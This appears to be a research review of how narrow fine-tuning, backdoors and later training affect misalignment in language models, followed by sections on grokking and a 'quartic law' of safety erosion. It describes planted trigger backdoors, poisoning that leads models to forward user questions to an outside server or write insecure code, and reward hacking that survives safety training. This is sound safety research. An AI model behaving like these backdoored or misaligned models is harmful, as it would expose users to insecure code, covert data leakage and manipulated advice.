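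By the end of training, the copy trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the other copy. Good data from an unrelated subject had removed nearly all the measured misalignment but left more of the narrow behaviour in place. Early stopping aims for roughly the same result.

The recovery was less complete than the 35-step figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, every misaligned behaviour became less common, but some had not returned to their original rates after 180 steps (720 examples). The timing of recovery, like that of onset, therefore depends on which behaviour is measured. *An Emergent Mirage* suggests that fast realignment may also be a brittle surface effect that depends on the distribution of the training data.

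Realignment may be fast because the model is returning to a persona it had already learned thoroughly. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned versions of two open models for three epochs under an aligned teacher, and the students became as aligned as the teacher. Under a misaligned teacher, students moved only part of the way towards the teacher's behaviour. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training explains the difference. If so, fast realignment may be limited to harmful behaviours, because safety training would not similarly help to remove a harmless habit, such as mentioning goblins.

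### What 10,000 benign examples leave behind

Wang and colleagues' main test used ordinary questions, so it could have missed misalignment that appears only with a cue. To look for such misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat (25, 250 or 2,500 steps). They tested the models with and without a system prompt that asks for the answer as a Python string.

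More chat training reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts, and chat training also reduced it under the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues plot the results for all three training lengths but state rates only for the longest, 10,000 examples. At that length, 0.41% of answers with the coding prompt were misaligned, which is about 10 of the 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three models). They give the rate without the prompt as 0% in one place and 0.1% in another, and describe the rate with it as 10 times higher.

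The result also held for GPT-4.1, with a different set of benign data, and with other coding cues, such as a note that the user is a Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment under the coding prompt after about 43,000 chat examples. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would miss this misalignment.

Still, the chat training removed nearly as much misalignment under the coding prompt as without it. Dubiński and colleagues note that GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gives misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that recall coding. The effect of the cue can be expressed as a ratio of odds:

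$$\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.20/0.80} \approx 7.4.$$

After 10,000 chat examples, the ratio was about 10, which is not clearly different from the earlier ratio, given that few misaligned answers remained and the coding prompts were not identical. The two-number model of leakage would give this result if the chat training lowered the default tendency $b$ but left the trigger's effect $w$ unchanged. The behaviour would then be rare with or without the trigger, but the trigger would matter as much as before.

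Mixing the same kinds of data in a single run hid much more of the misaligned behaviour than a later chat stage did, since GPT-4o trained with only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions under the coding prompt. The insecure examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the behaviour in coding contexts until the run ends, whereas nothing reinforces it during a later chat stage. This fits Wang and colleagues' advice to take particular care that data near the end of training is correct.

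Later training seems to remove less of a behaviour when its prompts are very unlike the ones that bring the behaviour out. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to hack rewards. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. More training on the same chat prompts might not have removed the rest.

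### Misalignment from the benign data itself

A short independent project in 2026 tried to build on the chat experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found misalignment in its control, which had never been trained on bad data. The control had trained for one epoch, about 625 steps, on 10,000 examples of the chat data that Dubiński and colleagues released. The software automatically added Qwen's default system prompt to every example. This identity prompt has one sentence telling the model that it is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud made it, and another telling it to be a helpful assistant.

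With the identity prompt, the control gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time on 26 test questions. With only the sentence about being a helpful assistant, the rate was 2.1%. The original Qwen model gave no misaligned answers under either prompt. Two more training runs produced similar gaps. The identity prompt had evidently become an accidental cue because it appeared throughout the training data.

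The effect is small and came from an informal set of 18 questions that the project's author wrote about practical decisions, such as whether to borrow on a credit card to buy a falling stock. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the identity prompt made almost no difference. The prompt also made the trained model less coherent, and counting incoherent answers narrowed the gap to 1.7 percentage points. The author suggests that the chat data contains some poor advice, or that the fine-tuning undid part of Qwen's earlier training. The project didn't vary the length of the chat training, so its results can't show when the effect began.

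In an earlier test in the same project, a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 60% of the time on 20 of the questions under the default prompt. After the chat training, the rate fell to 8.3%, close to the control's 6.3%. Most of the remaining misalignment could therefore have come from the chat data, and if so, more of that training would not have removed it. A fair baseline for a realigned model is the original model after the same benign training. Dubiński and colleagues compared their 0.41% with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so the chat data may account for some of that 0.41%.

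### Removing backdoors

A deliberately planted backdoor can be harder to remove than emergent misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that triggered behaviours can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that the adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

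Further training can remove a behaviour quickly when the training data contains its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in open models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The behaviours came in pairs: switching to French or German, writing positively or negatively, giving one of two fixed sentences, and writing in capitals or lower case. The models learned them in 50 steps of 1,024 text sequences each. Each backdoor made up 1% of the data, or about 500 examples.

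Bouger and colleagues then trained separate copies to ignore one trigger each. In 1% of the training sequences, the trigger appeared but the original text continued as normal. Twenty steps, which included about 200 such examples, were more than enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. The same number of steps on text without any trigger had no effect.

The effect on the other seven backdoors depended on which one the training targeted. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also stopped the French trigger from working. Targeting one of the fixed sentences left the French backdoor almost intact. After nearly all the training aimed at other behaviours, the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time their triggers did.

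To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each run changed the model's components. Let $d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change that removal run $i$ makes to the activations of component $\ell$ on prompts containing a given trigger, and let $d_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)}$ be the change made by the run that targets that trigger directly. The distance between the runs is

$$\sum_\ell \left| d_i^{(\ell)} - d_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

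In Llama-3.1-8B, this distance had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with how well the untargeted backdoor still worked. The backdoor typically kept working as the distance shrank, then failed abruptly once the distance fell below a threshold. A removal run that stopped just short of the threshold would appear not to have affected that backdoor.

Part of this correlation may come from how the distance is measured. When a trigger stops producing French, the activations on that prompt will naturally resemble those of a model trained not to produce French. The distance may therefore show that the backdoor is gone but not why. All the triggers also had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. A different kind of trigger might still work.

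#### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can plant a new backdoor and then remove it, hoping that this removes the old one too. Huang and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B as an agent that uses tools. They report that planting the new backdoor was enough to erase the old one in about 56% of cases. In 19 experiments, the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour. The old behaviour survived partly in 10 and fully in 15. These add up to 44 experiments, so if the count includes all 115, the share erased is about 62%.

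Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed most of the old backdoors that were left. Training it just to carry on with the user's task reduced the old backdoor's success rate to less than 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the new trigger and decline the harmful action did the same in 14 of 18. Models trained in this second way still recognised the new trigger every time. One model's middle-layer activations also showed traces of the old trigger after removal, although its answer was normal. Huang and colleagues used one training schedule throughout, so they don't show whether a longer removal stage would erase these traces.

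### Reinforcement learning that strengthens a hidden behaviour

Later training can also make a behaviour more common without containing any examples of it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included a few poisoned examples, in which the model passed the user's question to an outside server and used its reply. Some versions of the data taught the model to do this for any question, and others only when a trigger was present. The models then went through ordinary reinforcement learning on clean tasks, where using the server earned more reward because its answers were correct.

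| Model | Trigger needed | Start of the rise | Rate later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | After step 144 | Nearly 100% on training prompts by step 300, about 20% on new prompts by step 600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | About step 40 | About 98% on training prompts, about 13% on new prompts |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Not stated | About 30% on new prompts with the trigger by step 220, zero without it |
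| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | After about step 50 | About 73% on new prompts with the trigger by step 100, about 7% without it |

Before reinforcement learning, all four models used the server in at most 0.2% of cases, or about 1% by one measurement. A safety test at that point would probably have found nothing.

The behaviour may have been growing more likely during the long quiet period. If each step multiplied its odds by the same factor, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% would take as many steps as a rise from 10% to 53%, but only the second would be visible on a chart. The paper reports that Qwen3-8B never used the server in the first 144 steps, but also that answers using it began to earn a clear advantage at around step 80. These findings can't both be exactly right, since the model has to produce such answers before they can earn a reward. The model was presumably using the server occasionally,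 but too rarely to show up in the reported rate.

The amount of earlier learning made a difference. A version of Qwen3-8B with a smaller share of poisoned examples never developed the behaviour in 600 steps. Another version used the server about 2% of the time at the start and 97% of the time by step 144. Over that run, accuracy on the tasks rose from 44% to 97%, mostly because the model got its answers from the server.

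#### Activation without the trigger

The reinforcement learning did not noticeably weaken the link to the trigger. How well a trigger confined the behaviour depended mainly on the phrase. The experimenters trained nine versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different trigger phrase, and tested them before any reinforcement learning. Models trained with short medical phrases used the server in 28% to 29% of prompts without the trigger. These phrases barely confined the behaviour, since a model trained to use the server for any question did so 32% of the time. With structured phrases that resembled task instructions, the models used the server in only 0% to 18% of prompts without the trigger, and the experimenters chose one of these phrases for their main runs.

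Behaviours learned from the server's replies did spread beyond the trigger. In one experiment, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, and Qwen3-8B learned to copy it. On 103 new questions about printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68% by step 380, and the model could make the recommendation without using the server. In another experiment, the server's replies included insecure code. When the model answered new prompts without using the server, the share of its code that was insecure rose from 6% to 72%. In a control without poisoned examples, the rate stayed at 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation, which the experimenters attribute to its safety training.

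These results apply to behaviours that earn reward. The experimenters expect reinforcement learning to leave a behaviour unchanged if it doesn't affect reward and to suppress it if it lowers reward. But supervised training can bring back bad behaviour that seemed absent. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) describe models that pass tests of honesty and unlearning but lie and answer harmful requests after a single training step on benign data, and still do so after hundreds of steps.

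### Does longer narrow training make a behaviour harder to remove?

No published experiment appears to vary both the length of the narrow training and the length of the training that follows it. Souly and colleagues come closest. They found that at least 100 corrective examples reduced a backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. They also poisoned Pythia-6.9B, trained it to follow instructions for various lengths of time, and then gave it corrective examples, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. This shows that a backdoor can be removed after different amounts of instruction training. Because the experiment didn't vary the length of the poisoning, it doesn't show whether longer poisoning makes a backdoor harder to remove.

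Bouger and colleagues studied the Gaperon models, which had learned backdoors that made them switch to French and German from examples spread throughout pretraining. Twenty training steps aimed at removing one backdoor also removed the other. Long exposure had not made the backdoors especially durable, but this comparison is less direct because no copy of Gaperon learned them in a short run.

More initial exposure led to a stronger final behaviour in the reinforcement learning experiments with insecure code. Qwen3-8B's own code ended up insecure 26% of the time after training with 80 poisoned examples, 52% with 100 and 72% with 300. However, the later training rewarded using the server, so these results are little help in estimating how long removal would take.

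A simple calculation shows why the answer could go either way. Suppose a model shows the behaviour with probability $p$, and benign examples train it towards the alternative. The loss on each is $-\log(1-p)$, which pushes down the log-odds of the behaviour with a force proportional to $p$. Once the behaviour is rare, benign examples therefore hardly change it. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the number of steps $t$ needed to go from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is approximately given by

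$$\eta t = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} + \log\frac{1-p_1}{p_1}\right) - \left(\frac{1}{p_0} + \log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right).$$

The table sets $\eta$ to one. Its last column instead assumes that every step lowers the log-odds by one, which is closer to how the Adam optimisers behave. The units are arbitrary, so values can be compared only within a column, except that the two columns for plain gradient descent can also be compared with each other.

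| Rate before benign training | Plain gradient descent, steps to 1% | Plain gradient descent, steps to 0.1% | Equal-sized steps, steps to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 1,001 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 108 | 1,010 | 11.5 |
| 99.9% | 111 | 1,013 | 13.8 |

With plain gradient descent, a behaviour's initial strength barely affects how long it takes to remove, because nearly all the time is spent removing the last traces. This would explain why a little misalignment can survive thousands of benign examples. With equal-sized steps, removal takes two and a half times as long from 99.9% as from 20%. Part of the difference comes from the rise from 99% to 99.9%, which would hardly show up in a test of skill. Training past saturation could therefore make a behaviour harder to remove without appearing to strengthen it.

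A real model has far more than one adjustable number, and longer training might also change how it represents the behaviour. To find out, researchers could save checkpoints from a narrow run before and well after saturation, give each the same benign training, and test them at several points with and without cues from the original data. They would then need to train the models further to see whether the behaviour returned. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests whether suppression lasts through further fine-tuning on both benign data and data aimed at the suppressed behaviour.

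## Grokking: delayed generalisation in small models

Some small networks can answer every training example correctly but fail on new examples for thousands of training steps before learning to solve those too. Researchers call this grokking. If narrow fine-tuning works in the same way, a model that seems to have finished learning with its default persona intact could still change if training continued.

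### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97. In this form of arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock. There are 9,312 such division problems, and the network trained on half of them. The researchers represented each number with an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the examples how the numbers were related.

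Training accuracy reached nearly 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the half of the problems held out of training barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. With a batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training data.

Power and colleagues ran this experiment without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, because they wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. In their tests on another task, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalise, compared with most other adjustments.

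The delay also depended on the amount of training data. On that other task, when 25% to 30% of the problems were in the training set, removing another 1% of the problems increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. On one complicated formula, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the problems.

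### Progress beneath a flat accuracy curve

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that a network's solution had been forming for thousands of steps before its accuracy suddenly rose. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all additions modulo 113, with weight decay, and worked out how the finished network did the sums.

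The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past 112 means passing the starting point of the circle. To add $a$ and $b$, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for five values of $k$, called the key frequencies. Every term is at its highest when $c$ is the correct answer. At wrong answers, the waves largely cancel out.

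Nanda and colleagues could then test earlier checkpoints for this method. Removing the key frequencies from a checkpoint's output hurts its performance on the training data only if the network relies on them. Keeping only those frequencies shows how well the unfinished method works without the memorised answers. These tests divided the run into three phases:

| Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Change inside the network |
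|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Rises to 100% | Low | Memorises the training examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | 100% | Low | Gradually builds the general method |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | 100% | Rises to nearly 100% | Sheds the memorised answers |

So the network was building the general method for about 8,000 steps while test accuracy stayed low. A fine-tuned model that appears safe could be in a similar state. Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B looked normal on ordinary prompts but often misbehaved under adversarial ones, which is at least compatible with this possibility.

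These measures require knowing the final solution in advance. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) tested one that doesn't. It compares how far apart a network's activations are for problems with different answers and for problems with the same answer. In eight runs, this ratio passed its warning level an average of 950 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, at around step 5,100. But the method needs held-out problems with known answers, so it is closer to a more sensitive test of generalisation than to a warning based on training data alone. All eight runs generalised, so the false-alarm rate can't be estimated from them.

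### Why the general method can win

Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Usually this means larger weights, which weight decay opposes. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that this conflict favours whichever solution gets more confidence from the same size of weights. They call such a solution more efficient. Training minimises

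$$\text{loss on the examples} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the weight decay. If the general method is more efficient, the network can lower this total by strengthening it and weakening the memorised answers, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

The general solution replaces the memorising one because it is more efficient, but this happens late only if it is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with one memorising and one general solution, whose efficiency and learning speed they could set separately. When the general solution was more efficient but slower, test loss fell late. When both were equally fast, training and test loss fell together, and when the general solution was less efficient, test loss never fell.

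The theory also predicts that dataset size matters, because a memorising network has to store an answer for each new example, whereas a general method already covers it. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than generalising on very small datasets and less efficient on large ones. To test this, Varma and colleagues continued training networks that had already generalised, using only a small part of the same data. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy fell to near zero, although the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. As the theory had predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the size at which this happened.

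Grokking can also happen without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' main example, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation (techniques, such as weight decay, that discourage overfitting). However, their main runs lasted 40,000 steps, while Power and colleagues' network took around a million.

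### A proof for ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a much simpler model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. The model learns from $n$ examples with $m$ features each, where $m$ is larger than $n$. The correct answers come from a fixed weighted sum of the same features, so a perfect solution exists.

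The proof shows that training has three stages. Error on the training examples becomes small early, error on new inputs stays large long afterwards, and eventually that error becomes small too. With fewer examples than features, the data determine only some combinations of the weights. Gradient descent corrects these quickly and leaves the others near their random starting values. The leftover values do not increase error on the training examples, but they make predictions on new inputs worse, and only weight decay removes them.

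Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay, $\nu^2$ the variance of the starting weights and $\varepsilon$ the error that counts as small. For features drawn from a bell curve with variance $1/m$, Xu and colleagues give limits for $t_1$, the last step at which training error is still at least $\varepsilon$, and $t_2$, the first step at which error on new inputs is no more than $\varepsilon$:

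$$t_1 \le \frac{n}{2\eta s}\,\ln\frac{14m\nu^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(m-n)\nu^2}{8m\varepsilon}.$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the examples determine the combination of weights that they determine least. Xu and colleagues' default settings were 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate and starting variance of 1, and an error threshold of 0.01. A standard approximation for large random matrices puts $s$ at about 0.47, which gives the following limits:

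| Weight decay | Training error small by | Error on new inputs large until at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Step 1,500 | Step 1,200 |
| 0.0001 | Step 1,500 | Step 12,000 |
| 0.00001 | Step 1,500 | Step 120,000 |

The delay therefore depends almost entirely on weight decay, and at the highest value in the table the limits no longer guarantee a delay. A lower learning rate increases both times in proportion, so the delay is longer in steps but not in cumulative learning rate. Larger starting weights lengthen the delay slightly. In the experiments, a smaller training set also lengthened it, mainly because the model fitted the data sooner, while adding features had little effect. Small neural networks responded to these settings in broadly the same way.

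Here the delay is the time that weight decay takes to erase random starting values, with no competition between a general method and a memorised one. Very different processes can therefore produce the same late rise in performance, so the shape of the curve alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

### What makes the delay appear or disappear

Larger models may be more prone to grokking because they memorise faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and to memorise an equivalent amount of random data. Small models learned division faster than they memorised the random data, and they generalised without delay even when they had enough capacity to memorise everything. A consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster, though with a systematic offset.

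The time to memorise depended mainly on $f$, the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

$$\text{epochs to memorise} \approx 12\,e^{11.1f}.$$

The formula gives about 37 epochs for data that fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for data that fill half. A few thousand fine-tuning examples should fill very little of a large language model's capacity, so by this reasoning large models should fit them quickly and be more likely to show a gap afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek runs agree with this, but the formula comes from tiny networks trained from scratch, and LoRA limits the capacity available.

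The choice of examples matters as well as their number. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a network on half of all additions modulo 97. The network grokked when they chose the examples at random, but when they always put $a+b$ and $b+a$ in the same half, test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs, with the same number of training examples. The key frequencies still became somewhat stronger, so Nanda and colleagues' measure would have suggested progress towards generalisation even though the network did not generalise.

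Tian and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information in the training set. A random half covers about 74% of the distinct sums, because including either ordering of a sum is enough to cover it, while their altered half covers only 50%. That can't be the whole explanation, since Nanda and colleagues' network generalised from about 51% of the distinct sums, and networks in another study did so from about 36%. Those experiments used different settings, and Tian and colleagues' network might have needed more weight decay or a longer run.

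The other study, Manir and Rupa (2026), *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained several kinds of network on 20% of the additions modulo 97. It used five random seeds for each kind, and the results show how much the delay varies when only the seed changes.

| Network | Seeds that generalised | Delay after fitting the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 4 of 5 | 20,000 to 210,000 steps |
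| Four layers, first settings | 0 of 5 | – |
| Four layers, second settings | 5 of 5 | 40,000 to 54,000 steps |
| Eight layers, with stabilising connections | 3 of 5 | 24,000 to 48,000 steps |
| One-layer transformer | 5 of 5 | 30,000 to 76,000 steps |

Manir and Rupa conclude that weight decay is the main control on grokking and works only within a narrow range. The four-layer network failed to generalise at the higher weight decay because it could not fit its training data. However, the two settings also differed in learning rate and width, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. In the two-layer network, changing only the random seed changed the delay before generalisation tenfold, so a stopping point that was safe in one run would not reliably be safe in another.

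### Does spread work like grokking?

Two points support the analogy. First, broad behaviour can appear after a model has mastered the narrow task, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's Solve-Then-Generalize runs. Second, the broad solution may be more efficient. Soligo and Turner report that the generally misaligned solution reaches a lower training loss than the narrow one, even after accounting for the size of the weight change. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

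Efficiency alone would not delay the spread unless the broad solution were also slower to learn than the narrow one. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, a general solution that is both efficient and fast to learn produces no delay. Models trained on bad medical advice show little sign of learning the broad solution slowly, since they became misaligned within a few hundred examples. Models might learn it more slowly from insecure code, but no study has separately measured how fast they learn the broad and narrow solutions.

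Misalignment may have returned in *BLOCK-EM* because the penalty forced the model to find a slower route to the same broad, efficient solution. If so, this would be the closest parallel to grokking in the fine-tuning experiments. The parallel depends on the penalty, since misalignment levelled off under ordinary training on insecure code for more than one epoch.

#### Narrow learning is not memorising

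In the arithmetic experiments, a network that has only memorised its examples fails on new problems. A model fine-tuned on insecure code, however, also writes insecure code for new requests, so by the standards of grokking it has already generalised before any misalignment appears. The later misalignment is a further generalisation, from a rule about code to a change in the assistant's character.

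This undermines the argument from dataset size. A network must store more with each new answer it memorises, but a rule such as "insert a security hole when asked for code" is no more complex for 60,000 examples than for 6,000. More data of the same kind would not make the narrow rule less efficient, so the broad solution would need some other advantage. One possible advantage is that a persona already present in the model takes little extra learning, but a network that starts from random weights has no equivalent.

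#### One pass through the data

Most of the fine-tuning runs that researchers have tracked across checkpoints last one epoch, so the model never sees an example twice. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on five-digit addition with and without repeated examples. The network grokked when it saw the same 700 sums many times, but when it got a constant supply of new sums, training and test loss fell together and it did not grok. Two other tasks gave the same result.

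Even with endless new data, the loss fell in abrupt steps as the network learned each digit of the answer. A network can therefore learn suddenly without memorising first. A sharp rise in misalignment during a one-epoch run might resemble these steps more than it resembles grokking.

The fine-tuned models also haven't fit their training data perfectly when the trained behaviour begins to spread. If their training loss is still falling, they are still learning from their examples, so the late change needs no special explanation.

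Kopiczko and colleagues came closer to the conditions for grokking by repeating their examples many times. But the gains stopped at about the time the models had fitted the data, which is when the delay in grokking begins. They regard the benefit of repetition as unexplained.

#### Too little time for weight decay

Weight decay also has far less time to act. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which shrinks an unused weight by 0.1% per step. Over the 8,000 steps in which their network built its general method, that rate would shrink the weight by a factor of about 3,000. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01, both ordinary for LoRA, a run of 340 steps would shrink it by about 0.03%.

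In LoRA, weight decay shrinks the added matrices, whose product normally starts at zero, so it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. In ridge regression, by contrast, it removes what is left of the starting point. Weight decay could still favour a broad solution in LoRA if that solution needed a smaller change, and Power and colleagues found that decay towards a network's starting weights helped it generalise, though less than decay towards zero. But either effect would be tiny over a few hundred steps, so any preference for the broad solution in such short runs must come mostly from how gradient descent finds solutions.

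### Evidence from language models

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, object that grokking has little to do with practical training. They write that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings have failed, and that the delay generally shrinks as datasets grow. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this relied on greatly enlarged initial weights. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so that cause of delay doesn't apply.

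Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother changes in large models. They predict a sharp transition only when a model has two groups of solutions, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. A language model draws on many mechanisms that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report a weaker form of grokking in OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They examined ten checkpoints from its initial training, which passed through the data roughly once. When they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose some time after loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later. They found no point at which the model generalised on everything at once.

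The grouping method explains part of this pattern. Each group contained the questions that the model began to answer correctly and consistently at a particular checkpoint, so accuracy was bound to jump there. The method can't create the longer delays for later texts as directly, but ten checkpoints show the length of those delays only roughly. Loss on a text could also level off without the model having seen that text, so "memorised" doesn't mean the same thing here as in the arithmetic experiments.

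Sudden changes can also occur during fine-tuning. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) followed five kinds of model through LoRA training and found jumps in a measure related to how they ranked the target answer, while the loss fell smoothly. In tests of one small model on ten sentences, the measure levelled off by epoch 7, and three more epochs lowered the loss by 8% to 12% without changing the ranking. The jumps may be a threshold effect, because a ranking can flip abruptly when probabilities change smoothly. The findings also concern the ranking of particular answers, not behaviour under unrelated prompts.

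At a quarter of the learning rate, the transition did not occur within ten epochs. The paper cites this as evidence that the learning rate must exceed a threshold. But the run may have been too short. Ten epochs at a quarter of the rate amount to only two and a half at the full rate, and models trained at the full rate were still in the earlier regime through epoch 4.

#### Triggers that never appeared in training

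Inductive backdoors, which researchers described in late 2025, resemble grokking more closely. The trigger is missing from the training data, so the model has to infer it from a pattern among the triggers it did see. A model can fit every training example by memorising the known triggers, just as an arithmetic network can memorise its sums, but it can respond to the missing trigger only if it learns the pattern.

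This differs from the leakage to similar phrases that Souly and colleagues observed, which only requires the model to confuse phrases, not to learn a rule. To detect a delayed inductive backdoor, researchers would have to test known and missing triggers separately at each checkpoint, continue well after the model had mastered the known ones, and repeat the run with many seeds. In Manir and Rupa's two-layer network, one seed in five had not generalised after 400,000 steps, so a single failed run would be weak evidence that the backdoor could not form.

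## Mathematical accounts of drift during fine-tuning

Other theories describe small changes to the weights of an already trained model. They attribute drift in the default behaviour to the curved path the weights follow during training, to a pull towards the model's earlier state, or to the similarity between the training prompts and other prompts. All three could operate at once, but they imply different behaviour over the first few dozen steps.

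### The quartic law

A theory from February 2026 tries to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A model has billions of weights, but its safe behaviour seems to be highly sensitive to changes in only a few directions. If $d$ out of $n$ directions are sensitive, then on average a fraction $d/n$ of a random change's squared length lies in them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in a million, so harmless fine-tuning would barely affect safety if it changed the weights at random. But refusals of harmful requests can drop sharply within five training steps.

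The derivation begins with a measure of damage. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights before fine-tuning and $\Delta\theta$ the change so far. The alignment loss $\Delta u$ is the average fall in the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. If the starting model already matches the ideal distribution of answers, any change can only make things worse. The loss is therefore zero and flat at the start, and the first term that matters is quadratic:

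$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta .$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's answers respond to each change in the weights. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest of the top eigenvalues of $F$, which is the lowest sensitivity among the sensitive directions, and let $P\Delta\theta$ be the part of the weight change $\Delta\theta$ that lies in those directions. Then the loss is at least about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\lVert P\Delta\theta\rVert^2$.

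The second part of the derivation follows the path of the weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta^*$, and suppose that training moves the weights smoothly downhill. Training time $t$ is then roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and

$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg ,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and describes how the gradient turns as the weights move. The first term is a straight line and the second is the bend.

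Now suppose that training starts at right angles to the sensitive directions, so that $Pg = 0$. The straight part of the path then does no damage, but the bend can still lead into the sensitive directions. If it does so with a strength of at least $\gamma$, meaning $\lVert PHg\rVert \ge \gamma$, then for small $t$

$$\lVert P\Delta\theta\rVert \gtrsim \frac{\gamma t^2}{2}, \qquad \Delta u \gtrsim \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

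Movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of time because it comes from acceleration, like the distance a falling object covers. The damage grows with the square of that movement. (The published definition of $\gamma$ already includes the sensitivity, so $\lambda$ should not appear again in the final formula, and in the detailed proof it doesn't. The fourth power is the same either way.)

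If the loss grows exactly with the fourth power of training time, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. At a constant learning rate, damage that is just detectable at step 20 was a sixteenth as large at step 10. The table gives the loss as a multiple of the smallest detectable amount, with quadratic growth for comparison.

| Step | Quadratic growth | Quartic growth |
|---|---|---|
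| 5 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

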